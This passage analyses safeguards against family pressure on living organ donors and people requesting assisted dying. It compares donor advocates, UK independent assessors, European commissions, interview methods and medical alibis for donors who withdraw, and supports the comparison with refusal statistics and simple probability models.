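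Even a refusal rate for pressure alone would not show how well advocates detect it. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 prospective donors are under undue pressure. An advocate who identifies 35 of them and wrongly refuses 95 of the other 950 turns down 13% of donors. Someone who refused 13% at random would stop only six or seven of the 50 and wrongly refuse about 124 others. To distinguish the advocate from the random refuser, researchers would need to know which donors were really under pressure, perhaps from confidential interviews long after the decision.

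Comparing donors who had an advocate with donors who did not would also help. In 2015, Hays and colleagues knew of no data on the outcomes of different approaches to advocacy, and called for research on whether advocates affect donors' regret and satisfaction. They also wanted to know what happens to people who do not donate, whom an advocate may help most. The two surveys of advocates cannot supply this evidence because the advocates were answering questions about their own work. It therefore remains unproven that donors fare better with an advocate.

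Every American programme has had to provide an advocate since 2007, so researchers there no longer have a natural comparison group. They could compare donors from before and after the rule, but surgery and donor selection have also changed. More practically, they could randomly assign donors to a hospital's own advocate or an outside one and ask them a year later whether they had felt pressure and, if so, whether they had told the advocate.

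### Separating informing, assessing and assisting

Assisted suicide involves no organ recipient, but one professional can still have conflicting roles. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court's 2020 ruling made clear that assisted suicide is permissible under certain conditions, above all that the person decides freely. Most assisted suicides there seem to take place through right-to-die organisations. According to Braun and colleagues, these organisations refer members to helpers, including doctors and lawyers, who may inform a person about assisted suicide and its alternatives and also play an important part in judging whether the request is voluntary.

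Braun and colleagues recommend separating three tasks: informing and counselling the person, assessing whether the decision is free, and assisting in the suicide. They credit the idea to a 2021 discussion paper from Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, and to a 2022 article by Saß and Cording. A counsellor who has given a one-sided account may not notice that it swayed the patient. A doctor who has agreed to help a patient die may find it hard to tell him that his request seems to be his daughter's idea. An assessor who has done neither has less reason to overlook pressure on the patient.

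The German proposal goes further than requiring a second opinion, because the person who assists would not judge voluntariness. In Oregon, the attending physician informs, assesses and prescribes, and a second doctor checks only part of that work.

Dividing the work burdens a patient who is already very ill. She may have to tell her story to three professionals, wait for three appointments and do without the judgement of a family doctor who has known her for years. Each professional may also assume that another has asked about her family. Where qualified people are scarce, it would be reasonable to let one person both inform and assist her, as long as somebody else sees her alone and assesses voluntariness.

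The assessor also needs enough authority to stop or delay the process. In Ontario, the practitioner who first saw Mrs B was not involved in carrying out her death and suspected undue influence, but could not get the death postponed by even a day.

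## Approval by outside panels and regulators

In the United Kingdom, removing an organ from a living person for transplant is a criminal offence unless the regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, has approved the donation, even if the donor and surgeon both want to go ahead. The Authority cannot give approval until someone unconnected with the transplant has interviewed the donor and the recipient. In Ontario, no outside body had comparable power to delay Mrs B's assisted death.

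An outside decision-maker does not have to run a transplant programme or please a patient. But it knows the donor much less well than the clinic does, and it gets most of its information from people who want the donation to happen.

### How a British donor gets approval

The process starts when a doctor responsible for the donor's care refers the case. The Human Tissue Authority's *Code F* (2023) requires independent assessors to complete the regulator's training and to have no connection with the donor, the recipient or their families that might raise doubts about their impartiality. The person who explained the operation and its risks to the donor cannot act as the assessor.

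The Human Tissue Authority's *Guidance to Independent Assessors* (2015, last updated in 2024) states that assessors need no medical qualification and should not see anyone's medical notes. Most are based at a hospital with a transplant or referring unit, which gives them a room and often pays them, so they are less independent of the hospital than their title suggests. However, they report what they hear to the regulator rather than the clinical team, except for concerns about someone's welfare.

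The assessor first needs proof of who the donor and recipient are and how they know each other. Siblings bring birth certificates. Couples and friends can bring a marriage certificate, bills in joint names or photographs that span the relationship. Text messages are rarely enough on their own, and the regulator does not accept affidavits.

The assessor interviews the donor and the recipient separately. The donor must describe the operation and its risks in their own words. The assessor may prompt but not supply the answers, and must pause or reschedule the interview if the donor does not understand the risks. The assessor also asks about pressure and reward, and must spend part of the interview alone with the donor. If they meet by video, the donor pans the camera around the room, and the recipient may not stay on the call, even with the sound and picture off. Interpreters must be professionals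 with no personal tie to the donor, the recipient or the clinical team.

The recipient has to say whether they put pressure on the donor or know of anyone who did. The assessor then sees the two together, asks again about pressure and reward, and watches how they behave. If a donor talked freely alone but lets her brother answer for her in the joint interview, the assessor has reason to ask more. The assessor needs to repeat the questions tactfully, because a donor who has just confided something in private may be afraid of it coming out.

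The assessor's report must give reasons and, where possible, the donor's and recipient's own answers, so that the regulator can form its own view. Under the guidance, a bare statement that there was no evidence of coercion is not enough. In its example of a good answer, the donor finds it upsetting to watch her sister on dialysis, and both women deny that the recipient pressured her. This is much better documented, but it still relies on denials from two people who both want the transplant and who could give the same answers if the donor had given in to family pressure.

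To approve the donation, the regulator must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the consent is valid and that nobody has received or will receive a reward. It counts pressure as duress or coercion only if the donor can no longer make an independent decision, a standard close to the English test for challenging a will. Pressure that donors put on themselves is unlikely to meet this standard. If the report lacks detail, the regulator can ask for more information or a second interview. The donor, the recipient or the referring doctor can ask for a fresh decision.

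### Who gets the closest scrutiny

The Human Tissue Authority's staff usually decide cases in which the donor is a relative or friend of the recipient. Three members of its board must decide if the donor is giving to an unidentified stranger or taking part in a kidney exchange. Either staff or board members may decide if the donor has chosen a particular stranger, for example after an appeal on social media. According to the Authority's *Annual report and accounts 2024/25* (2025), the board has ten members, with backgrounds in business, administration and academia. Each member receives several cases a week on average.

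This division of work is sensible for detecting a trade in organs, because it is less obvious why a stranger would give a kidney for nothing. It is less suited to detecting family pressure. A woman who refuses to give a kidney to her brother may have to face him and both their parents, yet her case goes to the regulator's staff, while three board members consider donations to unknown strangers. Most of those donors have no sick relative to disappoint, except in exchanges, where donors usually give so that someone close to them can receive a kidney.

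The regulator also presumes that certain pairs had an emotional relationship before the question of a transplant arose, if they can prove the connection. Its list includes work colleagues, so an employee who gives a kidney to his boss could go through the ordinary route. The staff may examine such a case as carefully as a panel would. But if board members have limited time, they would do better to review donors who depend on the recipient for a job or a home than to review every donor to a stranger.

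### No refusals in five years

The Human Tissue Authority (HTA) approved 1,121 living organ donations in 2023, according to its *Trafficking for the purpose of organ harvesting*, and 1,105 in 2024, according to Porter's *Key Insights on Living Organ Donation in 2024*. The HTA's *2024/25 review* (2025) reports 1,115 approvals in the year to March 2025. The HTA (2026) reported 104 approvals in March 2026 and 81 in April.

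The Human Tissue Authority did not refuse any applications between January 2017 and December 2021, according to its response to a *Freedom of Information request* (2022).

It is hard to know what to make of this. Let N be the number of donors whose cases reach the regulator, q the fraction who are under undue pressure, and d the chance that the regulator notices the pressure and refuses. The expected number of refusals is Nqd, and the chance of seeing none is approximately

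e^(−Nqd)

At the regulator's current rate of about 1,000 cases a year, N would be 5,000. In the German survey by Suwelack and colleagues, four of 1,237 donors reported at least moderate pressure. At that rate, there would be about 16 such donors among the 5,000. A regulator that identified and refused one in five of them would refuse about three on average, with only a 4% chance of refusing none.

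So British donors may be under less pressure than German donors, or the regulator may detect little of the pressure that exists. Some of the four German donors might also have passed the British test, since a person can feel moderate pressure and still decide independently.

The regulator may also stop some donations without refusing them. If a donor tells the assessor she no longer wants to donate, the assessor helps her tell the transplant team, the doctor withdraws the referral, and the regulator does not need to make a decision. This may be kinder to her than a refusal, because the regulator has to tell the recipient why it refused. The prospect of an interview may also deter traffickers or lead clinics to turn away doubtful donors earlier. A count of referrals withdrawn after the assessor's interview would help to show how many donations stop without a refusal.

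NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) records 994 living donors in the year to March 2025, 121 fewer than the number of approvals. This difference is not a reliable measure of how many donors withdrew by choice. Some donors may have changed their minds, but a recipient can also become too ill, and the operation may take place the following year. Pairs in the exchange scheme can get approval before they have a match, and a donor who names a second recipient in case the first cannot use the organ needs a second approval. If a year passes without a transplant, an assessor phones the donor to check that nothing has changed.

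The lack of refusals matters for proposals that rely on these checks. Armitage (2025), in *An Even Fairer Exchange*, supports a proposal for the National Health Service to pay kidney donors £35,000, and argues that the existing evaluation, including the independent assessor's interview, should ease concerns about exploitation and coercion. But assessors have only worked in a system where any reward is illegal. If a large payment became normal, it would no longer serve as one of their clearest warning signs, and they would have to judge whether a donor's debts or her husband's plans for the money had determined her decision. Armitage suggests a wait of a year or two and a minimum income for paid donors, which would help protect people desperate to clear their debts but would do less to protect a donor from a husband's persistent pressure.

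### Commissions in Italy and Germany

Italian guidelines require a "third-party" commission, independent of the transplant team, to assess each living kidney donor and recipient. *Risk Assessment and Management for Potential Living Kidney Donors* (Tattoli, Santovito and colleagues, 2022) describes Turin's commission, which has a forensic pathologist, a nephrologist and a medical director. The hospital set it up, so it is less independent of the hospital than the British regulator would be, but a judicial authority gives the final authorisation.

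The commission meets the donor and recipient at the end of the evaluation. Its members read the medical records and earlier psychological assessments, interview the two separately, and compare their answers. They then sign a joint opinion, which can be negative or suggest further assessment or more time to decide. Unlike a British assessor, they can check the file for signs that the donor hesitated months earlier. The file may also make them too inclined to accept the clinic's favourable opinion of the donor.

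Between April 2011 and December 2020, the Turin commission assessed 116 pairs. Nobody withdrew consent, no pair mentioned outside pressure, and the commission perceived none. Even if the commission always recognised pressure, finding none in 116 cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. Some donors felt that they "had" to act because the illness had so badly affected the family, but a donor whose relatives had insisted might say the same thing.

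In Germany, a commission attached to the medical association interviews donors and looks for family pressure and organ trading. Its members are a doctor, a magistrate and a psychologist or specialist in psychosomatic medicine. *Resilience and quality of life in 161 living kidney donors before nephrectomy* (Erim, Kahraman et al., 2015) describes how the university hospital in Essen screened donors before they went to the commission. One specialist interviewed the donor and another interviewed the recipient. If the medical tests went well, both specialists later met the pair together.

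Of 154 potential donors, the hospital excluded 12, or about 8%, on psychosocial grounds. Seven seemed too mentally vulnerable, including one who wanted a medical excuse so that he could decline without offending his relative. Two admitted in a confidential interview that they could not make up their minds. The hospital suggested that donors decline if they were still undecided after at least two 50-minute counselling sessions. The other three could not show the close relationship with the recipient that German law required.

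A commission that sees donors only after this screening will probably refuse few of them, even if it assesses them well. The Essen results also suggest that a clinic can find reluctant donors despite its interest in transplants. Its specialists had hours to notice and explore a donor's doubts, which is hard to do in a single hearing.

Still, neither the clinics nor the commissions catch everything. Four donors reported at least moderate pressure to Suwelack and colleagues, and commissions had presumably already approved them. They may have been entitled to donate anyway, but if any of them was under undue pressure, both the clinic and the commission had missed it.

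### What applicants bring with them

A panel that asks for a birth certificate can be deceived by a forged one. The British requirement for photographs spanning many years makes a relationship harder to fake, but someone who invents a relationship may also be able to produce a false relative to vouch for it. Even a genuine birth certificate that helps prove two men are brothers cannot show whether one of them threatened the other.

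The regulator therefore wants assessors to look beyond the documents. Warning signs include a donor who is vague about his home or job, whose passport someone else is holding, or who appears to have been coached. Another is a large gap in wealth, age or education between donor and recipient. None of these is conclusive, as a shy man from a poor branch of a family might show several of them and still want to help his cousin. But assessors can ask about them instead of relying only on the evidence the applicants chose to bring.

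An earlier check may matter more for donors who live abroad. They may need a visa, and the clinical team may write a letter supporting the application. The regulator tells the team to examine proof of identity and relationship before considering such a letter. If the hospital waits for the assessor to find a false relationship, a trafficked donor may by then be in the country and under somebody else's control.

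Since 2022, British law has also covered buying and selling organs abroad. The Human Tissue Authority had referred 11 cases to the police by the time its chief executive described the change at a conference. Since April 2024, clinicians in England, Wales and Northern Ireland have had to tell the regulator if they reasonably suspect a transplant-related offence or learn that a patient has received an organ overseas. The regulator received an average of 3.5 reports a month in the first year. These can include lawful transplants abroad, so the figure is not a count of crimes.

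The Human Tissue Authority's *2023/24 review* called for more "professional scepticism" among clinical teams so that they would identify cases earlier. This is good advice for family pressure as well. A coordinator who has dealt with a donor for months may know that his father makes all the appointments, while an assessor who meets him once, without his notes, may never find out. The two also need to share what they know. For example, the coordinator could mention the father's behaviour in the referral letter.

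### The panel proposed for England and Wales

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have introduced a similar outside check for assisted dying in England and Wales, but the House of Commons defeated it on 11 September 2026. After two doctors had approved a request, a panel of a lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker would have had to agree that the person met the conditions, including that nobody had coerced or pressured them. The panel would normally have heard from the person and at least one of the doctors. An earlier version of the bill gave the panel's task to a High Court judge.

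There is a reasonable case for such a panel. A social worker may recognise a controlling relative whom a cancer specialist would take for a devoted one, and a psychiatrist may see that depression has made the patient easy to persuade. Doctors who knew they would be questioned might also ask about the family more carefully. Above all, the panel could refuse the request, and the family could not get around the refusal just by finding another willing doctor.

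The main objection is that the panel would be involved too late and would learn too little about the patient's situation. According to Perkins, relatives who apply pressure at home behave well in a lawyer's office, and they would probably do the same before a panel. The patient would already have told two doctors that the decision was her own, and might find it harder to say otherwise to three more strangers. The panel would also rely on the same doctors who had found no pressure.

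A rough calculation shows how much would depend on the panel's accuracy. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people who request an assisted death are under undue pressure. At the illustrative error rates from the discussion of second assessors, with a correlation of 0.5, two doctors would approve about 10 of the 50 pressured requests and 880 of the 950 others. If the panel then identified one in five of the remaining pressured requests, it would block two. If it also wrongly refused 1% of the 880 unpressured requests, it would block about nine of those. A panel that identified half of the pressured requests would block five, and still about nine unpressured ones. In either case, the panel would do less harm if it could postpone a decision when it had doubts, ask for another private interview, and refuse only if the doubts remained.

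Postponement also carries risks for people who are dying. British transplant teams should allow three to four weeks for a decision from the regulator, the Human Tissue Authority. In a group of patients half of whom would die within 30 days, about 38% would die during a three-week wait. For urgent liver donations, the Authority can phone the assessor after the interviews and give its decision by phone, before it has seen the written report. But a hurried approval relies even more on what one interviewer noticed.

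Assisted dying also has no equivalent of the organ recipient. In donation, the assessor knows who stands to benefit, can question that person alone and can watch donor and recipient together. A dying patient may have several heirs, or may not have told her family about the request. The panel could violate her privacy or alert someone she fears if it contacted heirs or relatives.

The panel would be most useful if it collected information that the patient and the two approving doctors had not provided. It could require a statement from every assessor who had seen the patient, including any who had refused approval, and speak to a nurse or carer who had been in the home. In Mrs B's case, the panel would then have learned of the first practitioner's suspicion, which was not in the two approvals, and could have postponed her death.

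## Private interviews and screening for family pressure

Panels, second assessors and donor advocates can act on pressure only if they know about it. The patient or donor usually knows most, and a private interview is the obvious way to ask. But answering honestly can be risky, for example when a donor has to go home to parents who have threatened to cut her off.

### Seeing the person alone

The interviewer first has to speak with the person without relatives in the room. If interviewers ask relatives to leave only when something seems wrong, the request sounds like an accusation, and a controlling relative may refuse to go or question the person about it later. Clinics can reduce these problems by seeing every patient or donor alone and telling families about this in advance. Australian assessors are trained to speak with the person alone, according to White in *The Australian experience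 of safeguarding in assisted dying*. The Dutch review committees and the British transplant regulator also expect private interviews.

A private interview protects a patient from family pressure only while it lasts. A patient who relies on her husband for meals and medicine may worry about what he will hear afterwards, so the interviewer should explain at the start who will see her answers. She may still say nothing about pressure at the first meeting. If the same interviewer visits again, she has more time to decide whether to trust them, although some dying patients cannot wait for a second visit.

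A relative who interprets at the interview can soften the questions or change the answers. In New South Wales, 122 of the 2,146 people who had a first assessment in the year to June 2025 had a first language other than English, and 32 needed an interpreter, according to the NSW Voluntary Assisted Dying Board's *2024-25 Annual Report*. Neighbouring Victoria requires interpreters to have professional accreditation, but from 19 April 2027 its health department will be able to waive this in exceptional circumstances if no accredited interpreter is available. The waiver may be the only way to interview someone who speaks a rare language. But an unaccredited interpreter may come from the same small community as the family, so a phone interpreter who does not know them could be a better choice than an acquaintance who can attend in person.

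### What to ask

Questions about what other people have said and done are harder to deflect than "Is anyone pressuring you?", which a person can easily answer with a no. The answers can also reveal pressure that the person would not describe as pressure.

One such question is who first suggested an assisted death or a donation. A woman who has talked about assisted dying for years and a woman whose son brought it up last week may give identical reasons for wanting it. The son's suggestion does not by itself establish pressure, since he may have raised a wish his mother found too hard to voice. In donation, somebody usually has to tell the donor that a relative needs an organ, so it is more useful to ask how the family chose this donor and whether anyone else had refused.

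Asking what would happen after a refusal helps to distinguish pressure from devotion. One brother may say that he would feel terrible, another that he would lose his job in the family firm. The Canadian Association for Community Living (2016), a disability organisation, retells a Dutch case from Hicks's review in which a wife no longer wanted to look after her sick, elderly husband and gave him a choice between euthanasia and a nursing home. He chose euthanasia because he was afraid of being left among strangers. Asking the question would have revealed this, but an interview protects a patient only if the interviewer acts on the answer, and the husband's doctor already knew that the request was coerced and ended his life anyway.

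Interviewers should also ask about timing, because someone who freely wants to die may still be pressured to do it sooner. The association describes Louise, an Oregon woman with a degenerative neurological disease who had asked for an assisted death. Her doctor, her mother, a friend and an advocate from a right-to-die group worried that she would become too ill to go through with it. The advocate had also arranged for a newspaper reporter to fly in. Louise said she was almost ready but wanted a week with her mother, and complained that "everyone is ganging up on me, pressuring me". Her supporters may have been right that she was running out of time, but they could have told her so and still left the date to her.

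Asking who would benefit from the death or donation is more awkward. A recent change, such as a carer moving into the house or the recipient lending the donor money, is more informative to an assessor than the ordinary prospect of an inheritance. The person being assessed may not know who would benefit, as when a father doesn't know that his son is in debt.

### Comparing the answers with other evidence

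Assessors can compare a person's account with the medical file and with what others have noticed. If a man says he has wanted an assisted death for years but told his family doctor in the spring that he would never consider it, the assessor should ask what changed, though he may have a good answer. The same question arose when Mrs B changed her mind within a day.

Canadian practitioners have to report how they concluded that a request was voluntary. Health Canada found that in nearly every case of MAID in 2024, the practitioner had consulted the person directly. Most practitioners also used other sources, such as earlier consultations, relatives or friends, medical records, and other professionals involved in the person's care. They most often reported three sources, but they relied on a single source for 21.2% of people on Track 1 and 12.6% on Track 2, or about 3,400 people. In most of these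 cases, that source was presumably the person. The published figures do not show whether practitioners spoke with people in private.

More sources are better only if they are independent of each other. A patient's husband, a daughter who lives with him, and a doctor who has heard about the patient's wishes only from him might all give the husband's account. A home nurse who has seen the patient without the husband present would add more than any of them.

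Belgian law requires the doctor to discuss a euthanasia request with the team treating the patient and to make sure the patient has had an opportunity to discuss it with family (Marijnissen, Chambaere and Oude Voshaar, 2022, *Euthanasia in Dementia*). Dutch law sets no requirement about the family. The Belgian rule about the treating team seems useful because nurses may have seen how relatives behave when no doctor is present. Contacting the family is riskier for the patient's privacy, so giving the patient an opportunity to talk to relatives is safer than requiring the doctor to do so.

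### Structured tools for donors

Transplant centres interview donors differently, so a donor might pass at one hospital and fail at another. Standardised tools are meant to reduce this variation. Martinelli and colleagues name two: the Stanford Integrated Psychosocial Assessment for Transplant in the United States, and the ELPAT living organ donor Psychosocial Assessment Tool (EPAT) in Europe.

A structured tool makes it harder for an interviewer to forget a question or skip an embarrassing one. But donor evaluations cover much more than pressure. If a centre combined everything into one score, a stable, well-informed donor with plenty of friends could score well even if his father had threatened to disinherit him. Interviewers should therefore report strong evidence of coercion separately, and it should stop a donation whatever the total score.

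It would also be misleading to judge a tool by how often two interviewers agree. When pressure is rare, they will agree about most donors simply because both say that there is none. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. If two interviewers each flag 5% of donors at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of donors. If they agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.47. Among 1,000 donors, they would both flag the same 25 and disagree about another 50.

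Even perfect agreement would not show that the interviewers were right, since both might believe the same rehearsed story. To find out whether a score predicts anything, researchers would have to follow donors for years and ask them about pressure or regret. But centres turn away the candidates with the most worrying scores. Those who remain may have such similar scores that the tool seems to predict little, even if it was good at identifying the people who were turned away. It would help to follow up people who did not donate, or to record scores without showing them to the selection team, though withholding scores would be hard to justify if an interviewer had found clear signs of coercion.

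### The vulnerability assessment proposed in Canada

In *Carter v. Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that some seriously ill adults had a right to a doctor's help to die. The court accepted that Parliament could still protect vulnerable people from being induced to end their lives at a moment of weakness. In 2016, before Parliament had passed its assisted dying law, the Canadian Association for Community Living proposed five criteria for identifying vulnerable people.

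Assessors would ask whether the request came from suicidal thinking rather than sound reasoning, and whether the suffering behind it was mainly psychological and social. They would look for inducement, undue influence or coercion by others, and for low resilience to such risks. The fifth criterion was whether the person was actually, not just potentially, vulnerable. The association wanted risk factors such as poverty, disability or an exhausted carer to lead to further questions and, where possible, to help, not to exclude everyone who had them.

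This would have made assessors ask about a patient's life as well as the diagnosis. An assessor who asks about care at home may learn that a woman feels like a burden and that her daughter keeps telling her she is one. The association also recognised that assessors would need valid tools and a detailed protocol, and that doctors should not have to do all this work alone.

The criteria are too broad to test for pressure. Psychological and social concerns are extremely common among people who choose an assisted death. The association cites Oregon figures for 1998 to 2013 in which 91.4% were concerned about losing autonomy and only 23.7% about pain or inadequate pain control. If the second criterion flags most applicants, it does little to show which ones need a closer look. The association also counts hopelessness and distorted judgement due to depression as forms of inducement. These are good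 reasons to assess capacity and offer treatment, but they can occur without pressure from anyone. An assessor who finds no depression might also wrongly conclude that there is no pressure.

The association wanted the Criminal Code to require a vulnerability assessment and a review of each request by an independent authority before the death. Parliament left the decision to two practitioners. They can still ask all the questions the association proposed, but no outside authority receives the answers before the person dies.

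### Training assessors

In every Australian state, clinicians who assess eligibility for voluntary assisted dying must first complete government-approved training and score at least 90% on a test. White, a professor of end-of-life law, writes that the training covers voluntariness and teaches ways to detect coercion, such as asking why the person wants to die.

If questions about voluntariness accounted for a tenth of the marks, an assessor could get them all wrong and still reach a pass mark of 90%. A written exam also can't test whether a doctor would notice a frightened glance at the door, or would dare to ask a seemingly devoted wife to leave the room. A practical exercise on pressure, with its own pass mark, would be a better test.

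Assessors also need practice. At the end of June 2025, New South Wales had 346 authorised practitioners, and 189 of them had supported at most one patient in the previous year, although some may have qualified only recently. In the Netherlands, doctors who give second opinions through the SCEN programme must carry out at least 20 consultations every five years to stay certified, according to Marijnissen and colleagues. They must also attend at least ten meetings with colleagues to discuss their work. These meetings may be more valuable than the consultations, because a doctor who misses pressure usually gets no sign of the mistake, but a colleague who hears about the case may notice the pressure.

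### How many requests assessors refuse

Assessors very rarely refuse a request because they think it is not voluntary. In Canada in 2024, they did so 45 times, or for about 0.2% of all requests. Of these refusals, 21 were on Track 1, nine were on Track 2, and 15 had no track decided. Track 2 has far fewer requests, so its refusal rate was about seven times higher, at roughly one in 140 compared with one in 970 on Track 1. Even if all 15 undecided cases belonged on Track 1, the Track 2 rate would be about four times higher.

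People on Track 2 may be under more pressure, perhaps because many have depended on their families for years, or their assessors may have more chance to notice it. Track 2 assessments last longer, and practitioners used four or five sources of information for 34.9% of the people who received MAID on Track 2, compared with 25.0% on Track 1. Nine refusals are too few to show which explanation is right. If the longer assessments account for the difference, assessors are missing pressure on Track 1.

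In New South Wales, assessors found 175 people ineligible at the first assessment and 35 at the second in the year to June 2025. The NSW Voluntary Assisted Dying Board gives two main reasons, a diagnosis that did not qualify and a lack of capacity. Assessors there have to decide on every criterion, even after finding that a person's illness does not qualify. A lack of voluntariness was presumably found less often.

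New Zealand has a lower threshold for stopping an application, which must end if anyone involved suspects pressure. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Registrar (Assisted Dying) Annual Report to the Minister of Health* (2026) records no such case among the 1,289 applications active in the year to March 2026. At the Canadian rate, there would have been two or three, and the chance of seeing none would be about 8%. New Zealand's rate may therefore not differ much from Canada's, although one would expect more cases under a rule that requires only suspicion.

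New Zealand's rule is so severe that doctors may be reluctant to use it. A doctor with a slight suspicion might see the patient alone again, or arrange more care at home, rather than record something that would end the application. Some patients may also withdraw when a doctor asks about their family, and 42 people withdrew that year. Doctors would probably record more cases of suspected pressure if the law let them pause the application while they investigated.

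### When the pressure comes from the clinician

An interviewer who concentrates on the family may overlook the doctor's influence on the patient. Psychiatrists use the terms transference and countertransference for the feelings that patients and doctors develop towards each other, often without noticing. A doctor who has run out of treatments may feel guilty whenever she visits a patient and be relieved when he asks to die. According to guidance from the US National Cancer Institute, quoted by the Canadian Association for Community Living, a patient may sense when the doctor thinks an early death would be best for everyone, and feel even more of a burden. A patient whose doctor dislikes the idea of an assisted death may instead stop mentioning it for fear of being abandoned.

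Victoria responded by banning health practitioners from being the first to raise voluntary assisted dying with a patient. Critics call this the "gag clause". Parliament voted in November 2025 to replace it, but it remains in force until the new rules take effect on 19 April 2027, according to *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying*, from Victoria's Department of Health.

The ban ensures that no patient first hears of assisted dying from a doctor who has just given bad news, and then mistakes the mention for a recommendation. It does not prevent relatives from suggesting it, or doctors from arguing for it once the patient has asked. It also disadvantages patients who do not know that assisted dying is legal or how to ask for it. The Voluntary Assisted Dying Review Board (2025), which oversees the Victorian law, calls the ban a significant barrier. The board still hears of practitioners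 who ignored or obstructed patients' requests, a form of pressure that the ban does not prevent.

From April 2027, doctors, nurses, psychologists, and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health practitioners will be able to raise assisted dying, but only as part of a conversation about end-of-life care. A doctor or nurse practitioner who does so must take reasonable steps to ensure that the patient knows about treatment and palliative care and their likely outcomes (Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues, *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025). Other health workers must tell the patient that a doctor is the better person to discuss it with. Breaking these rules counts as unprofessional conduct.

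The 2022 Canadian guideline goes further and tells doctors to raise MAID with patients who might qualify. The argument is that people cannot choose an option they have never heard of. But if doctors have a duty to mention MAID, they will sometimes raise it with a patient who is frightened, or who has come about something else, such as help at home. Victoria's new rule seems a better compromise, because it lets the doctor judge the moment and requires the alternatives to be discussed in the same conversation. It would be better still if the doctor had to record who raised the subject first and someone else then assessed whether the request was voluntary.

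### What people leave out, and what they do not see

Even a careful interviewer may learn little from a donor. The 193 Egyptian liver donors each had a confidential interview of about half an hour before surgery, with mainly open questions, and two reviewers independently assessed every case. Abdeldayem and colleagues found that 170 of the donors were firmly determined to donate. These donors gave reasons for donating and none against, wanted surgery as soon as possible, and tended to have short interviews. Many said only that they wanted to help. A devoted son would behave this way, but so would a son who had promised his family not to say anything that might stop the operation.

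The other 23 donors said at first that they were undecided. They worried about the risks to the recipient, complications for themselves, or whether they could trust the health system. None cited pressure from relatives. All 23 went on to donate. They may have had their questions answered, or found it easier to talk about surgical risks than about their families.

Donors can also contradict themselves without noticing. Martinelli and colleagues report that the 20 kidney donors who denied having felt pressure, even after their own kidneys had failed, indirectly expressed some ambivalence, especially about how quickly everything had happened. Ambivalence is not evidence of pressure, and most people would have mixed feelings about such an operation. But the donors' ambivalence would not have shown up on a form whose only question was whether they had felt pressured.

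Men and women may describe the same expectation differently. In one of the first surveys of donors' motives, also cited by Martinelli and colleagues, men tended to see their gift as extraordinary and were more ambivalent, while women described donation as an extension of their family obligations. A woman who has always looked after everybody may not experience her family's expectation as pressure, because nobody has ever needed to apply any. The survey is old, and the pattern of who donates varies. In the Egyptian group, almost two-thirds of the donors were men, and sons and brothers outnumbered daughters and sisters by more than two to one.

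People who hide family pressure need different help from people who do not notice it. Someone who is hiding pressure may disclose it if the interviewer can offer protection, such as a way to refuse that the family will not discover. Promising secrecy does not help a donor who sincerely believes that nobody has influenced her. The interviewer can still ask her whether other relatives were possible donors and how the family treated anyone who refused. Her answers may show that the family punishes refusal, but they will not show whether she would have donated without the pressure.

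## Ways to withdraw without blame

A clinic may be able to weaken family pressure even if an interviewer cannot detect it. Pressure usually works by making a person worse off if they refuse. A man who will not give his brother a kidney may face years of blame, but only if the family learns that he refused. If he can refuse without their finding out, he can avoid that blame without having to tell an interviewer what his parents said to him.

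Suppose that donating is worth v to him, leaving the blame aside, so that v is negative if he would rather not donate. Blame would cost him c. If the family is certain to know that he refused, he will donate whenever v is greater than −c. If they merely suspect it, with probability s, and blame him in proportion to their suspicion, he will donate only when v is greater than

−s·c

If c is 10 and his family will know whether he refused, he gives in even when v is −9. If they think there is a 16% chance that he refused, he gives in only when v is above −1.6. A brother who would donate gladly has a positive v, so a private way out does not change his decision.

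### The medical excuse

A medical excuse is meant to keep that suspicion low. The donor tells someone on the donor team, often the advocate, that he does not want to continue. The team ends the evaluation and tells the recipient or the family, without further explanation, that he is not a suitable donor. His real reason stays in his own record, which the recipient cannot see.

The excuse is believable because centres turn away so many willing people. According to *Psychosocial Impact of Being Denied as a Living Kidney Donor* (2025), nearly half of American kidney donor candidates are denied. Of 64 denied candidates who answered its survey, 30% said they were denied for a pre-existing condition, 25% for poor kidney function and 19% for an anatomical abnormality.

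*Barriers to Living Kidney Donation* describes 291 candidates, of whom 197 did not donate. Forty-five of the 197 withdrew, about 16 of them because the recipient had become ineligible or had received a kidney from a deceased donor. At most 29 therefore withdrew for reasons of their own, and 152 did not donate for reasons other than withdrawal. If the families of these 181 candidates were told only that the candidate was "unsuitable", they would be right to suspect a refusal about 16% of the time.

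But people who are turned down for a medical reason have little cause to hide it. If nine in ten of the 152 told their families the diagnosis, only about 15 would share the vague explanation with the 29 who had backed out. A family that heard only "unsuitable" and suspected a refusal would then be right about 66% of the time, and the reluctant brother would give in at any v above −6.6. Centres cannot stop people from discussing their own health, but they can tell every family at the start that the team never explains why a donor is unsuitable, so that its silence does not look like a special arrangement.

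Donors also need to know in advance that an excuse is available. *Opting out* (Thiessen, Kim and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 148 consent forms that American centres used for kidney donor evaluations. Of these forms, 98% stated that the donor could withdraw, but only 21% offered an excuse, which American researchers usually call an alibi. Another 23% stated that the team was willing to tell the recipient that the person was not a potential donor. More than half therefore offered neither. Only 24% addressed whether a decision to withdraw would stay confidential, and only 23% addressed whether the reasons would.

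Some advocates may offer an excuse in conversation, and centres may have changed their forms since. Even so, a donor who has read only that he may withdraw at any time will probably assume that telling the recipient is up to him. *Potential Living Kidney Donors (LKD) Concerns About Opting Out and Preferences for an 'Alibi'* (Yu, Thiessen and colleagues, 2017) found that a third of potential donors would be uncomfortable telling the recipient that they had opted out, and that many had never heard of alibis. Thiessen and colleagues want every centre to include a general offer of an alibi in its consent form. This seems right, since a donor who has to ask for an excuse must admit his doubts to someone who may want the transplant to go ahead.

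It is unclear how many people would use an alibi. Researchers interviewed seven people who had opted out of donating at one American centre. None had used an alibi, though all seven thought centres should offer them. Their most prominent reason for opting out was lost wages, which is easier to explain to a relative than fear or reluctance. People who most needed to hide their decision may have been the least willing to be interviewed.

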